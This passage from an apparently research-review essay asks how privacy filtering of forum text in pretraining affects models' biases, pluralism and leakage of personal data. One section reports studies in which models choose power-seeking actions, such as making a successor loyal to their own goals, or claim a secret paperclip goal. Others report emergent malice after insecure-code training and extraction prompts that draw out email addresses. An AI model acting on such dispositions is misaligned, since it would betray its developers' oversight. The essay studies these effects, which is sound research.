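Replacing right-leaning Reddit posts with right-leaning news improved the detection of hate speech against men by 3.2 points and against Black people by 0.8, but worsened it for Muslims by 0.6 and for White people by 0.5. Replacing left-leaning Reddit posts with left-leaning news improved detection for White people but worsened it for women. Removing forums can reduce one bias and strengthen another, although most of these differences are small and could be due to chance.

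The contrast between political sides is more consistent. Copies trained on left-leaning text were better at detecting hate speech against minorities, while those trained on right-leaning text were mostly better at detecting it against men and White people. When detecting misinformation, each side's models were stricter with the other side's media. An exclusion list that covers one side's forums more thoroughly could therefore bias a moderation tool, even if every removal had a sound privacy reason. Combining the partisan models in a vote raised accuracy on one hate speech test from 88.8% for the best single model to 90.2%, so the models had evidently learned different things.

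Stranisci and Hardmeier conclude that filters for harmful content reduce such content but also leave vulnerable groups less well represented. Removing names doesn't eliminate stereotypes either. Cohen and colleagues left pronouns in their anonymised text and warn that a model can still learn gender bias from them, for instance if "she" usually refers to the nurse.

Later work has looked at full pretraining corpora. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) sampled the training text of Olmo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia. Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in every corpus, and the ratio in the pretraining corpora ranged from 1.7 to 2.6 to one. Across eight policy issues, such as migration and welfare, the positions in each corpus and those of its model had an average correlation of 0.88. For Olmo 3, the correlation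 was already 0.92 before post-training.

This does not show that the text caused the positions, because the pretraining corpora also correlated with one another, at 0.96 on average. A model's positions would probably match another model's corpus almost as well as its own. The corpora's developers used different sources and filters, which changed how strongly the text leaned to one side on some issues but hardly ever changed which side. An ordinary privacy filter is therefore unlikely to reverse a corpus's overall leaning.

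Some causal evidence comes from another kind of source. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) cites an experiment in which continued pretraining on Chinese state media made models more favourable to the Chinese government.

### Text about AI and an assistant's dispositions

The clearest test of whether pretraining shapes an assistant's dispositions varied the text about AI in the pretraining data. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained four models with 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens each. For one, they used a blocklist to remove text about AI and about hostile non-human characters such as HAL 9000, which made up 9.3% of the main pretraining data, and repeated other text to replace it. For two others, they kept all the text and added artificial documents, amounting to about 1% of the data, in which AI systems behave badly for one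 model and well for the other.

They then told each model that it was an AI and gave it thousands of choices between two actions. In one choice, the model is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to the model's own. The table shows how often the base models chose the bad action. The added documents covered only the first set of topics.

| Pretraining text | Topics in the added documents | Other topics |
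|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

All four models then received the same post-training, consisting of supervised fine-tuning and preference training. When told to be helpful, honest and harmless, the unfiltered model still chose the bad action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained on text about well-behaved AI. The model trained on extra stories of bad behaviour also did better than the unfiltered one. Tice and colleagues suggest that post-training can more easily correct behaviour that a model has already learned to represent, which would fit the 4chan results.

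This experiment shows that a filter can change a model's dispositions without affecting its scores on standard tests. After post-training, the model trained without text about AI scored 53% on MMLU, the same as the unfiltered model. A privacy filter that removed a similar share of text about people's private lives could change how an assistant treats people, and the change might not show up in its MMLU score.

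However, choosing between two written options is much easier than behaving well over a long task, and Tice and colleagues trained only one model per corpus. The subject is also a special case, because text about AI is obviously relevant to a model that has been told it is an AI. The link between a forum thread and an assistant's manners is less direct.

### Does post-training create a character or select one?

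The strongest evidence that post-training shapes a model's positions comes from *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025), which tracked the positions of four Llama and Qwen models on 550 questions about topics such as immigration and abortion at many points during post-training. Supervised fine-tuning set most of those positions, often very early. Training a small Llama model on WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, raised the probability of a neutral answer on immigration by 0.38, mostly in the first tenth of training. The same model trained on Alpaca, a set of artificial instructions, hardly became more neutral and gave more answers in favour of immigration.

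Preference training rarely changed these positions, because the preferred and rejected answers in standard datasets express nearly the same values. It did change them when the researchers built pairs of answers with clearly different values. This suggests that an assistant's opinions depend more on the examples a developer chooses for post-training than on whether the pretraining corpus contained Reddit.

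In *The Persona Selection Model* (2026), Marks, Lindsey and Olah of Anthropic set out the opposing view that post-training selects among characters a model has already learned to represent. To predict the next post in a forum thread, a model has to represent the participants' goals, personalities and ways of writing. Post-training then selects and refines one character, the assistant, from what the model has learned about people, fictional characters and machines.

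This account explains some results that otherwise seem odd. Models trained to write insecure code without being asked begin to express a wish to harm people, as if they had learned from the training that the assistant is a malicious character. The effect disappears if the training prompts request insecure code, because the assistant is then following instructions. When the researchers gave Claude Opus 4 the start of a sentence about its secret goal, it wrote that the goal was making paperclips, a stock example from writing about dangerous AI. They consider it extremely implausible that post-training encouraged this. Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete their account is.

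Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, compared how pretraining and fine-tuning influence a model's cognitive biases. They swapped fine-tuning data between pretrained models and measured more than 30 biases. Models with the same pretraining had more similar biases than models with the same fine-tuning data. But pretrained models can differ in design as well as in training text, so the result doesn't show that the text was responsible.

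The rapid changes that Bhatia and colleagues found fit both views. A model might change its position quickly because fine-tuning is powerful, or because it had already learned how a neutral speaker talks and only had to switch to talking that way. The researchers did not vary the pretraining text, so they can't tell these explanations apart.

The results may differ mainly because of what the post-training examples covered. WildChat and Alpaca contain many answers on social and political questions, so a model trained on them learns a position directly. Tice and colleagues' safety examples were mostly about toxic or dangerous requests, but their tests were about deception and power-seeking, and the influence of pretraining survived in those tests. If coverage is the explanation, excluding forums should have little effect on an assistant's tone in ordinary conversations, which post-training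 covers thoroughly. It could matter more in situations that few post-training examples describe, such as a family dispute in which two relatives have each told the assistant something in confidence.

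## Understanding of human disagreement

Suppose people split 55 to 45 on whether Tomasz, who wrote the invented forum post, should step in between his mother and his sister. An assistant advising him could draw on four separate abilities. It could recognize that people disagree, and so avoid presenting one answer as obvious. It could predict how many people hold each view. It could give each side's reasons, for instance that a silence gets harder to break the longer it lasts, or that both sides end up blaming the go-between. And it could follow an argument, noticing when someone concedes a point or answers an objection nobody made.

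A model can have one of these abilities without the others. A survey table would teach it the 55% without any reasons, while a novel might give both sides' reasons without showing how common either view is. Forum threads could teach all four, so excluding forums might harm a model's understanding of disagreement more than its factual knowledge. No published experiment seems to have tested this. Researchers have compared finished models with people, or base models with post-trained ones, which gives only indirect evidence about privacy filters.

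### Why alignment researchers want these abilities

Alignment research tries to make AI systems act in line with people's intentions and values, which is harder when those values conflict. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) describes three ways for a model to handle this. Under Overton pluralism, the model gives every reasonable answer to a question. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of views the public finds acceptable. Under steerable pluralism, the model faithfully adopts whichever perspective someone asks for. Under distributional pluralism, the model gives each answer as often as a particular population would.

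These aims lead to different behaviour. If 100 people in Tomasz's position asked for advice, a distributionally pluralistic model would tell 55 of them to step in and 45 to stay out. An Overton-pluralistic model would explain both views to all 100. An assistant that helps two people settle a dispute would also need to follow their argument as it develops, which neither definition requires.

Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025) warn in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs* that models that leave out viewpoints can distort public debate and marginalise communities, and that an answer can seem neutral while omitting minority views. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that listing more views only helps if people actually support them or find them defensible, and that the result of any test depends on who supplied the reference views.

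### Comparing a model's answers with a survey

To test whether a model can predict how many people hold each view, researchers compare its distribution of answers with a survey's. A common measure is total variation distance (TVD), which is half the sum of the differences between the two shares for each answer:

TVD = ½ Σ |p_i − q_i|

Here, p_i is the share of people who chose answer i and q_i is the model's share. If people split 55 to 45 and the model splits 90 to 10, the distance is

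½ × (|0.55 − 0.90| + |0.45 − 0.10|) = 0.35,

so 35% of the model's answers would have to change for it to match the survey. A distance of zero is a perfect match, and one means that the distributions don't overlap. The model in this example got the majority view right, so a test that checks only the most common answer would give it full marks. A model that knew nothing and split its answers evenly would have a distance of just 0.05.

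TVD ignores the order of the options, so mistaking "strongly agree" for "agree" counts as much as mistaking it for "strongly disagree". Wasserstein distance, another common measure, penalizes answers more the further off they are. Both measures need a large survey. With only 100 respondents, even a model that predicted the true split of 55 to 45 would have an average distance of about 0.04 from the survey. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) therefore estimates the human shares from all respondents in two large surveys, although it tests models on a small sample of them.

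Researchers can get a distribution of answers from a model in two main ways, which *Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) calls emulation and estimation. In emulation, the model answers many times as an individual respondent, and the researchers count the answers. In estimation, the model states the percentages directly. The choice of method can reverse which model looks better.

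### Post-training and the range of opinions

Grief-Albert and colleagues compared three base models with their post-trained versions on 59 economic questions from a 2019 Pew Research Center survey. They tested predictions for all respondents together and for six groups, such as Republicans and Protestants. For emulation, the models gave interview answers in their own words, and another language model matched each answer to a survey option. The table shows the average TVD, where lower is better.

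| Model | Emulation, base | Emulation, post-trained | Estimation, base | Estimation, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 0.263 | 0.458 | 0.236 | 0.213 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.248 | 0.372 | 0.278 | 0.285 |
| Olmo 3 32B (3.1 when post-trained) | 0.274 | 0.427 | 0.223 | 0.185 |

Post-training made all three models much worse at emulation, but it made two of them better at estimation. The post-trained models gave very similar answers each time, even at a setting that makes output more random. They exaggerated differences between groups to about twice their real size, while the base models shrank them to about 70% of their real size.

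The base models were not very accurate either. Splitting answers evenly among the options gives a TVD of 0.271, and the base models beat this in only 11 of 21 comparisons. They beat it in 20 by Wasserstein distance, so their wrong answers were usually close to the right ones. Claude Opus 4.6 gave the best estimates, with a TVD of 0.142, but Grief-Albert and colleagues couldn't test its base version because Anthropic hasn't released it.

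*Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025) used a method closer to emulation, measuring the probability that a model assigned to each answer. In tests of three model families on seven datasets, post-training moved the models further from the target distribution in 20 of 21 comparisons. The exception was a task about random draws from an urn rather than people's opinions.

One of the datasets contains survey questions from many countries. On a scale where zero is a perfect match, the three base models scored between 0.088 and 0.108, while the post-trained versions scored between 0.163 and 0.274. The base models come from Google, Alibaba and Meta, which presumably used quite different corpora, yet the base models' scores are much closer to one another than to those of their post-trained versions. Ordinary differences between corpora may therefore affect the range of opinions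 less than post-training does. But all three corpora probably contained forum text, so these results don't show what would happen without it.

How post-training affects a model's ability to predict people's answers depends on how much those people disagree. *SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) combined 20 datasets on opinions, choices and judgements, and tested 45 models. A perfect match scores 100, and a model that does no better than predicting an even split scores zero. Post-training raised scores by up to 40 points on questions where people nearly all agreed, but the gain shrank as disagreement grew and eventually became a loss. For a question with two options, the change from gain to loss comes at a split of roughly 76 to 24. Post-training would therefore tend to make a model worse at predicting the 55 to 45 split on Tomasz's question.

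Hu and colleagues say this happens because pretraining rewards a model for giving some probability to everything people might write, while preference training rewards it for concentrating on the answer raters like best. The highest score was 40.8, from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025. Applying the same formula to Claude Opus 4.6's average distance on the Pew questions gives about 48, but the questions differ too much for this comparison to measure progress.

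Users don't always lose out when a model's answers vary less. *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* attributes most of the apparent drop in diversity to post-trained models leaving out irrelevant or unhelpful content and writing longer answers that combine points a base model would spread over several. Tomasz may well prefer one answer that gives both views to an answer that gives one of them at random. But these changes don't explain why post-trained models give nearly the same answer when someone asks them to play many different people.

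Developers can also use post-training to widen the range of answers a model gives. Sorensen and colleagues' method trains a base model on collections of varied answers, including many people's survey responses. The resulting models matched or beat their base versions in 20 of 21 comparisons on new datasets. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes training a single small model to present several perspectives. A developer whose assistant keeps giving one side of an issue should therefore check its post-training before blaming a privacy filter. Pretraining still matters because post-training data offers fewer political views to learn from. Ceron and colleagues found that post-training data contains less politically engaged text than pretraining corpora do.

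### When annotators disagree

Annotators are people who label text, for example as hateful or harmless. Developers often keep only the majority label, which hides the difference between a text that splits annotators 55 to 45 and one that they all find hateful. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (Ni, Fan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models can predict such splits in labels for hate speech, emotions and the helpfulness of chatbot replies.

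Ni and colleagues tested separately whether the model can predict how much annotators disagree and what share of them choose each label. If a share p of annotators choose a label, the variance is p(1 − p), which is 0.2475 for a 55 to 45 split and 0.09 for a 90 to 10 split. The correlation between the model's variance and the annotators' variance shows whether the model can tell contested texts from clear ones, but not whether it can tell which label most annotators chose. If 80% of annotators call a post hateful and the model predicts 20%, the two variances are equal even though the prediction is off by 60 percentage points. Ni and colleagues therefore also measured the gap between the predicted and actual shares, which equals TVD when there are two labels.

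One study compared reasoning models, trained on problems with checkable answers, with ordinary post-trained models built from the same base models. On texts where at least a third of annotators disagreed with the majority, the reasoning models predicted the split among annotators more accurately in only 18% of comparisons. On a random sample of texts, they were more accurate in 62%. Training on problems with one right answer may teach a model to settle on one answer even when people disagree. But reasoning itself isn't necessarily the cause, since asking the ordinary models to think step by step improved their predictions for contested texts in 70% of comparisons.

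Models can predict a group's average opinion better than people can, including members of that group, according to Amin, Tian and colleagues (2026) in *From Fallback to Frontline*. They attribute this to statistical advantages, such as less random variation in a model's guesses, not lived experience. A model that accurately predicts how many people hold a view may therefore still be poor at explaining why they hold it. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of research on annotator disagreement, reports that researchers usually haven't checked models' explanations of disagreement against what annotators do.

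Simulated populations also tend to vary too little. In *Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives* (2026), people's ratings of books had a standard deviation of 1.30, while the standard deviations for five models ranged from 0.35 to 0.99. Asking GPT-4.1 to write as different people raised the standard deviation of its ratings only from 0.57 to 0.70.

### Giving each side's reasons

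Poole-Dayan and colleagues asked a representative US sample of 1,208 people to write their views on questions about politics, work, religion and family. Each person then voted on other people's statements and rated how well eight models' answers represented their view. The researchers grouped people who voted alike and counted a group's viewpoint as covered if its average rating was at least 4 out of 5.

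Participants held six viewpoints on gun control. A model that covered only support for stricter laws (held by 61%) and one mixed position (5%) would score 2/6, or 0.33. Weighting viewpoints by their number of supporters would raise the score to 0.66. Across all 60 questions, the models' unweighted scores ranged from 0.35 to 0.41. If a viewpoint counts as covered when any of the eight models represented it, the score is still only 0.69, so the models tended to miss some of the same views.

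Coverage also depends on what the user has said. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* (Mundada, Surana and colleagues, 2026) split people's free-form answers into separate claims and checked how many of them a model's answer included. Models covered fewer views when the user revealed a belief. If Tomasz says he wants to step in, he may hear less about why he shouldn't. This looks like flattery rather than a lack of knowledge, since the same models covered more views when the user hadn't stated an opinion.

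Reasons that people draw from their own lives seem especially hard for models to supply. *DOCKET* (Spangher, Peale and colleagues, 2026) collected 42.3 million public comments on proposed US regulations and asked models to suggest changes to the same proposals. Only 18% to 30% of the models' feedback matched points in real comments. The models' feedback tended to be general where people gave evidence, technical detail or personal experience. Most models also agreed more with government bodies than with labour unions, and asking them to adopt a persona didn't solve this.

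### How Dolma kept Reddit but lost its arguments

A corpus can include a forum without preserving its disagreements. Dolma includes Reddit, but Soldaini and colleagues stored each opening post and comment as a separate document. They also tried joining the comments in a thread into a dialogue, and putting the whole thread in one document. Models trained on separate documents scored best on their tests, perhaps because the formatting used to join posts interfered with training. But those tests cover subjects such as school science and everyday physical tasks, and none measures how well a model follows an argument, so a format that scored worse might have been better for that.

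Dolma's length and vote limits remove more of the exchange, although they were set for reasons other than privacy. The 500-character minimum for comments was part of a general clean-up. All the participants in Poole-Dayan and colleagues' study stated their views in 300 characters or fewer, so this minimum would have removed every statement.

Soldaini and colleagues dropped comments with fewer than three votes because these are more likely to be deep in a thread or to provoke emotional exchanges. But people also answer each other's objections deep in a thread. The filter can also remove the comments that divide readers most, because the vote count is upvotes minus downvotes. A comment with 60 upvotes and 58 downvotes has a score of two and is dropped, while one with three upvotes and no downvotes is kept.

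Suppose one person answers Tomasz with "She's not scared, she's proud", and another writes 600 characters on why pride and fear can look the same in a parent. Dolma would drop the first reply and might keep the second, but the model would be trained on the second without the claim it answers. Comparing the public models trained on Dolma with and without Reddit can therefore show the effect of long, popular comments, but not of threads.

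*Olmo 3* describes flashcards made from forums on academic subjects. They keep even less of the argument, since they are multiple-choice questions with one correct option. Adding five billion tokens of them in a late-training test raised the MMLU score by three points.

### What forums offer that other text may not

Forum threads are one of the few sources in which people with opposing views answer each other directly, readers vote, and someone occasionally changes their mind. On the Reddit forum ChangeMyView, people post an opinion, invite others to challenge it, and award a "delta" to a comment that persuades them. *I understand your perspective* (2026) uses about 20,000 of these posts and 1.2 million comments, all from before 2016. A model trained on complete threads could learn which objections people raise, how the poster responds, and which argument persuades the poster. When an essay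 describes an opponent's objections, the opponent can't reply that the author has misunderstood them.

Forum users give reasons they might not put in an essay. Someone might write, "I stepped in when my brother and father fell out, and now neither of them calls me." This explains an opinion through experience, but it is also personal information about three people. A filter that removes whole documents would lose many such reasons, while one that masks only the personal spans would keep most of them.

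Spangher and colleagues' results suggest that models already lack this kind of reasoning, and filtering out forums could widen the gap. But the models they tested were probably trained on plenty of forum text, so keeping forums evidently isn't enough to close it.

### Other sources of disagreement

Forums are a poor guide to how many people hold each view. Their users choose to take part, a few of them write far more than the rest, and votes reward opinions that are popular on that forum. If 80% of the comments on a family-advice forum favoured stepping in, but only 55% of the public did, a model that learned the forum's share perfectly would be off by 25 percentage points. Feng and colleagues found that forum text can also shift a model's political leaning.

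Surveys are a more direct source, and their published tables contain percentages instead of individuals' posts. *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data* (Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned models on 3,362 survey questions, with answers broken down by group, and the models became better at predicting public opinion. A developer could therefore teach a model a lot about how many people hold each view without any forum text, although surveys rarely explain why people chose their answers.

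Books, essays and opinion columns include people's reasons for their views, and opinion text did well in Myntti and colleagues' experiments on general abilities. Debate sites such as Kialo, where users arrange arguments for and against a claim in a tree, are another option. *PERSPECTRA* (2026) combines Kialo arguments with Reddit comments to get more natural and varied language, which suggests that Kialo alone doesn't show how people usually argue.

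Public comments on regulations have more detail. Spangher and colleagues estimate that about 30% of commenters bring specialised knowledge. Agencies have to respond to significant comments, so the records contain replies as well as opinions. But 30.6 million of the 42.3 million comments went to a single agency, the Federal Communications Commission, and many of those were near-identical texts from organised campaigns. People who comment on regulations also aren't a representative sample, and their comments can contain names and personal stories that need filtering.

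The privacy case for using discussions is strongest when participants agreed to the use of their words, but collections of such discussions are small. Poole-Dayan and colleagues' participants wrote at most 3,624 statements of up to 300 characters each, or roughly 270,000 tokens. Dolma's Reddit text is about 330,000 times as large. Collections of this size are useful for testing and post-training but can't replace forums in pretraining.

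The evidence for replacing forums is strongest for learning how many people hold each view, which surveys measure better. Essays, debates and public comments could plausibly supply many of the reasons people hold those views. The back-and-forth of an argument looks hardest to replace, but none of these studies measures how well models follow such exchanges, so the effect of losing them is unknown.

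### An experiment to settle the question

An ablation could measure that loss by training matched models on five corpora. Forum text, or whatever replaces it, would make up 9% of each, about the share of forums and comment sections in Wettig and colleagues' web corpus.

| Corpus | What fills the 9% |
|---|---|
| No forums | Other web pages |
| Selected comments | Long, upvoted comments as separate documents, as in Dolma |
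| All comments | Comments of any length and vote count, as separate documents |
| Whole threads | The same comments in their original order, with one thread per document |
| Substitutes | Essays, debates, public comments and survey reports |

Comparing whole threads with no forums would show what is lost by excluding forums, and comparing whole threads with substitutes would show whether other text can make up for that loss. Comparing whole threads with all comments would isolate the effect of splitting threads, and comparing all comments with selected comments would isolate the effect of Dolma's length and vote limits.

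The developer should separate forum pages from the rest of the web crawl, mask identifiers, and give each participant a consistent label within a thread so that it is clear who is replying to whom. It would be worth trying two or three thread formats first, because Soldaini and colleagues suspected that formatting caused their poor results.

Judging by Wettig and colleagues' computing times, each run with their settings of 1.2 billion parameters and 150 billion tokens would take about 810 hours on an H100 chip. Three seeds per corpus would bring the total to about 12,000 hours. Models this small may predict people's answers to opinion questions no better than assuming an even split, as was true of several larger models in SimBench. The developer should therefore repeat the comparison between whole threads and no forums with seven-billion-parameter models trained on 300 billion tokens, which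 would take roughly 9,000 hours per run.

Each ability needs its own test:

- **Knowing that people disagree:** correlate the model's variance with people's variance on a mix of contested and uncontested questions.
- **Predicting how many hold each view:** measure TVD on representative surveys published after the training text was collected, so that the model can't have memorised the results. Use both emulation and estimation.
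- **Giving each side's reasons:** have people who hold each view judge whether the model's answer represents their reasons. Repeat the test with a user who has already stated an opinion.
- **Following an argument:** show the model a discussion and ask which earlier point a reply answers, and whether the speaker has conceded anything. Use recorded discussions whose participants consented, not Reddit threads, so that the model trained on threads doesn't benefit from a familiar layout.

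The developer should test the base models first, then give them all the same ordinary post-training and test them again. It should also give a separate set of copies post-training like Sorensen and colleagues', which preserves a range of answers. If whole threads help the base model and the advantage remains only after this second kind of post-training, the model learned something from forums that ordinary post-training hides. Keeping the forums would then do little for users unless the developer also changed the post-training.

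## Choosing a filter that loses less

Forum text may teach a model things it can't learn from other text, but the people who wrote it still have a claim to privacy. A developer can often protect their privacy and keep the text useful by identifying the exact harm to prevent, choosing the filter that prevents it with the least damage to the text, and then testing what the model loses.

Personal data has to be filtered out before training, because it is hard to remove from a finished model. In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) planted details about invented people in known parameters of two models, then applied the best current unlearning methods. Judging by the models' answers, the details seemed to be gone. But the methods had largely missed the parameters that stored them, and attacks could bring the details back.

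### Naming the harm

Suppose a corpus contains a forum post in which Tomasz gives his email address and describes his sister Dana's quarrel with her mother. A model trained on the post might reveal his address to a stranger. Masking email addresses would prevent that and change hardly any text. The model might also reveal the quarrel to Dana's next employer. To prevent that, a filter must also mask names so that the story is no longer linked to hers.

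To keep former colleagues from recognising Dana, the filter also has to change or remove details such as the clinic and the city. Tomasz may object to any company training on his family's troubles, however well it hides their names. In that case, the developer would have to ask his permission or leave the post out.

Once it is clear what harm a filter should prevent, a finer filter usually removes less useful knowledge. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tried to remove medical knowledge from models while keeping their knowledge of biology. They trained models with 521 million parameters on text after filtering out 3% to 50% of the tokens, either individually or as whole documents. For the same loss of medical knowledge, filtering individual tokens preserved more knowledge of biology. At 1.8 billion parameters, a model trained on token-filtered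 text predicted medical text about as well as a model trained on unfiltered text with 1/7,000 of the computing power, compared with about 1/30 for document filtering.

Rathi and Radford either replaced the unwanted tokens with a marker or left them visible without training the model to predict them. The second method would protect privacy less well. A model trained that way wouldn't learn to produce the name "Dana", but the name would still be in its input while it learned to predict "quit her job at a clinic". A user who supplied the name might then get the model to produce the rest.

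### Six remedies compared

| Remedy | Privacy gained | What the model may lose |
|---|---|---|
| Consistent placeholders | Hides names and contact details, but the story may still identify someone | Facts tied to the hidden names |
| Blank redaction | Hides the same details and makes one person's mentions harder to connect | The same facts, and often who did what |
| Rewriting by a language model | Can also change jobs, places and other clues | Original wording, dialect, hesitation and argument |
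| Excluding selected sites | Protects everyone on those sites, unless copies survive elsewhere | Everything on those sites, including harmless threads |
| Licensed or consented text | Consent respects the writer's choice, but a licence may not | Most conversation, because so little is available |
| Differentially private training | Limits what any one passage can teach the model | Rare facts and some general ability |

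Placeholders are usually better than blanks for threads because a reader can still follow who is speaking about whom. Models also handled distinct placeholders better in prompts. But a consistent label makes it easier to collect clues about one person. Using new labels in each thread, as Cohen and colleagues did for each document, limits this.

Rewriting could turn "a clinic in Leeds" into "a job in another city", which no masking tool would do. But it takes a lot of computing. By the usual estimates, having a model rewrite a text at the same length takes about two thirds as much computing as training a model of that size on it. The rewriter may also miss a clue, invent a detail or make everyone sound alike, so a developer should check a sample of its output for these problems.

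Licensed collections contain little that could replace forum posts. Pleias, a company that supplies training data, describes its Common Corpus as rights-cleared and lists government records, legal archives and scientific literature among its contents. A forum's owner could license its posts, but that would settle copyright without showing that Tomasz had agreed. Text from people who did agree is still too scarce for pretraining.

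Site exclusion works best when it is selective. A developer could exclude forums for patients or for teenagers but keep forums about gardening or old computers and mask the personal details in their posts.

### What differentially private training costs

Differential privacy limits how much a trained model can depend on any one record. It leaves the text unchanged and alters the training method. *PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation* (2026) gives the standard definition, which compares two datasets, D and D′, that differ by one record. For every set of possible results S, a private training method M must satisfy

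P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ S) + δ

A smaller ε (epsilon) means stronger protection, and δ (delta) is a tiny allowance for exceptions. Suppose ε is 2, so e^ε is about 7.4. If a model trained without Tomasz's post had a one-in-a-million chance of giving a certain answer, including the post could raise that chance to at most about 7.4 in a million, plus δ.

To do this, the training program works out how each example would change the model and caps the size of that change. It then adds random noise to the combined changes from a large batch of examples. Grammar and common facts appear in so many examples that they outweigh the noise, but a detail from a single example doesn't.

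Google's VaultGemma, released in September 2025 with one billion parameters, was then the largest open model trained from the start with differential privacy. *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) reports an ε of at most 2 for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. To keep the noise small relative to the signal, the team used about 518,000 sequences in each of 100,000 training steps. That comes to 53 trillion tokens, or four passes through a 13-trillion-token dataset. Training on that many tokens would take roughly 1,300 times as much computing as training one of Wettig and colleagues' slightly larger models, even without the extra work of capping each example's influence.

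They chose these settings using the method in *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models* (McKenna, Huang and colleagues, 2025), which predicts the best use of a given amount of data, computing and privacy. The best choice is generally to train a much smaller model on much larger batches than usual. The table compares the resulting model with two trained without differential privacy.

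| Test | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (trivia questions) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |
| HellaSwag | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| Social IQa | 46.2 | 49.3 | – |

The largest loss is in factual recall. Gemma 3 is a newer model with a different training recipe, so privacy doesn't account for the whole gap. The small difference on Social IQa is only weak evidence that private training preserves social reasoning, since models of this size do poorly on that test anyway. In a blog post, Sinha and McKenna (2025) describe the private model as about as useful as ordinary models from about five years earlier.

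VaultGemma also makes more false statements. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) had models write encyclopedia articles on scientific topics and checked each claim against the real article. The real articles supported 39.5% of VaultGemma's claims and 50.3% of Gemma 2 2B's. Gemma 2 2B has twice as many parameters but was trained on the same mixture of data. GPT-2 scored 39.1%, although its training data predates the articles. A private model may therefore make up facts it failed to learn instead of leaving them out.

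The same researchers found a smaller effect when they fine-tuned a six-billion-parameter model on Wikipedia articles, some of them about recent AI products, and checked its claims about those products. Without differential privacy, 37.7% of the claims were right, compared with 33.8% with ε at 16 and 31.6% with ε at 8. Private fine-tuning can require only modest extra computing. *Towards Privacy-Preserving Code Generation* (2025) found no statistically significant increase in time or energy when fine-tuning models for programming, though it compared only a handful of models. However, private fine-tuning protects only the fine-tuning data, and a model may already have memorised Tomasz's address in pretraining.

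VaultGemma's guarantee covers one sequence at a time, so it weakens quickly when information repeats. With five copies of the same passage, the factor of 7.4 rises to e^10, or about 22,000, which guarantees almost nothing. Actual leakage may be far below that limit, but it isn't zero. *VaultGemma* reports no detected memorisation in a test of about a million samples from the training data. Diwan, Wang and Alabi instead tested about 14,500 passages that appear at least five times in the Pile (*Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*). Given the first half of a passage, VaultGemma completed 7.6% of them exactly, compared with 10.9% for Gemma 2 2B.

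The researchers also tried 200 simple prompts such as "Email address of Mark is", and two of the answers contained real people's details that the researchers could confirm online. They couldn't check whether those details came from the training data.

To apply differential privacy, a developer training on forum posts could treat all of one person's posts as a single record, which Sinha and McKenna recommend where data belongs to identifiable users. This would protect someone who mentions the same illness in 50 posts, but not someone whom many other users discuss. It would also make it hard for the model to learn anything that only one user knows, such as how to fix an obscure boiler, and such knowledge is part of what makes forums worth keeping. Differential privacy may suit a small model trained on hospital records, provided that its users can check its facts, better than a general assistant.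 It may also be stronger than a developer needs if outsiders never get the model's parameters. *PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation* points out that private training defends against someone who has those parameters, while users of a deployed model see only its outputs.

### Removing some people's data can expose others

A filter can fail to protect privacy even when it removes exactly what the developer intended. Borkar and colleagues showed this with GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters. They inserted real email addresses into Wikipedia text, each only once, and fine-tuned the model on the result. They gave the model 25,000 short prompts and collected every inserted address it produced.

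Next, they deleted those addresses from the text and fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original model. Given the same prompts, the new copy produced addresses that the first had not. They had to delete addresses and retrain four times before these prompts produced no more. Deleting a random tenth of the addresses also exposed new ones. Chance doesn't seem to explain this, because five models retrained without any deletions revealed fewer new addresses.

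The newly exposed addresses had been almost as easy for the first model to predict as the ones it leaked. They seem to have been the next most likely to leak, so removing the first group exposed them. Someone whose data was safe could therefore be exposed when other people opt out.

Borkar and colleagues' other experiments suggest that removing more identifiers still reduces the total risk. The model produced 57 addresses when half of them were in the text and 283 when all of them were. The danger comes from partial removal, such as honouring removal requests one by one or using a detector that finds only the easiest identifiers. Developers should therefore mask every email address, not only those that a model has already leaked or whose owners complain.

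Later training can also make a model reveal addresses that it didn't reveal before. Borkar and colleagues found 177 such cases. When they repeated the training without text that shared names with those addresses, the model revealed only ten of them. A pretraining filter could therefore lose some of its benefit if the developer later fine-tunes the model on unfiltered customer emails.

All these results come from fine-tuning on a small dataset, so they are weak evidence about pretraining on trillions of tokens. After each stage of training, developers should test whether the whole filtered model leaks information about people whose data remained, as well as people whose data they removed.

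### Why a topic is easier to remove than personal writing

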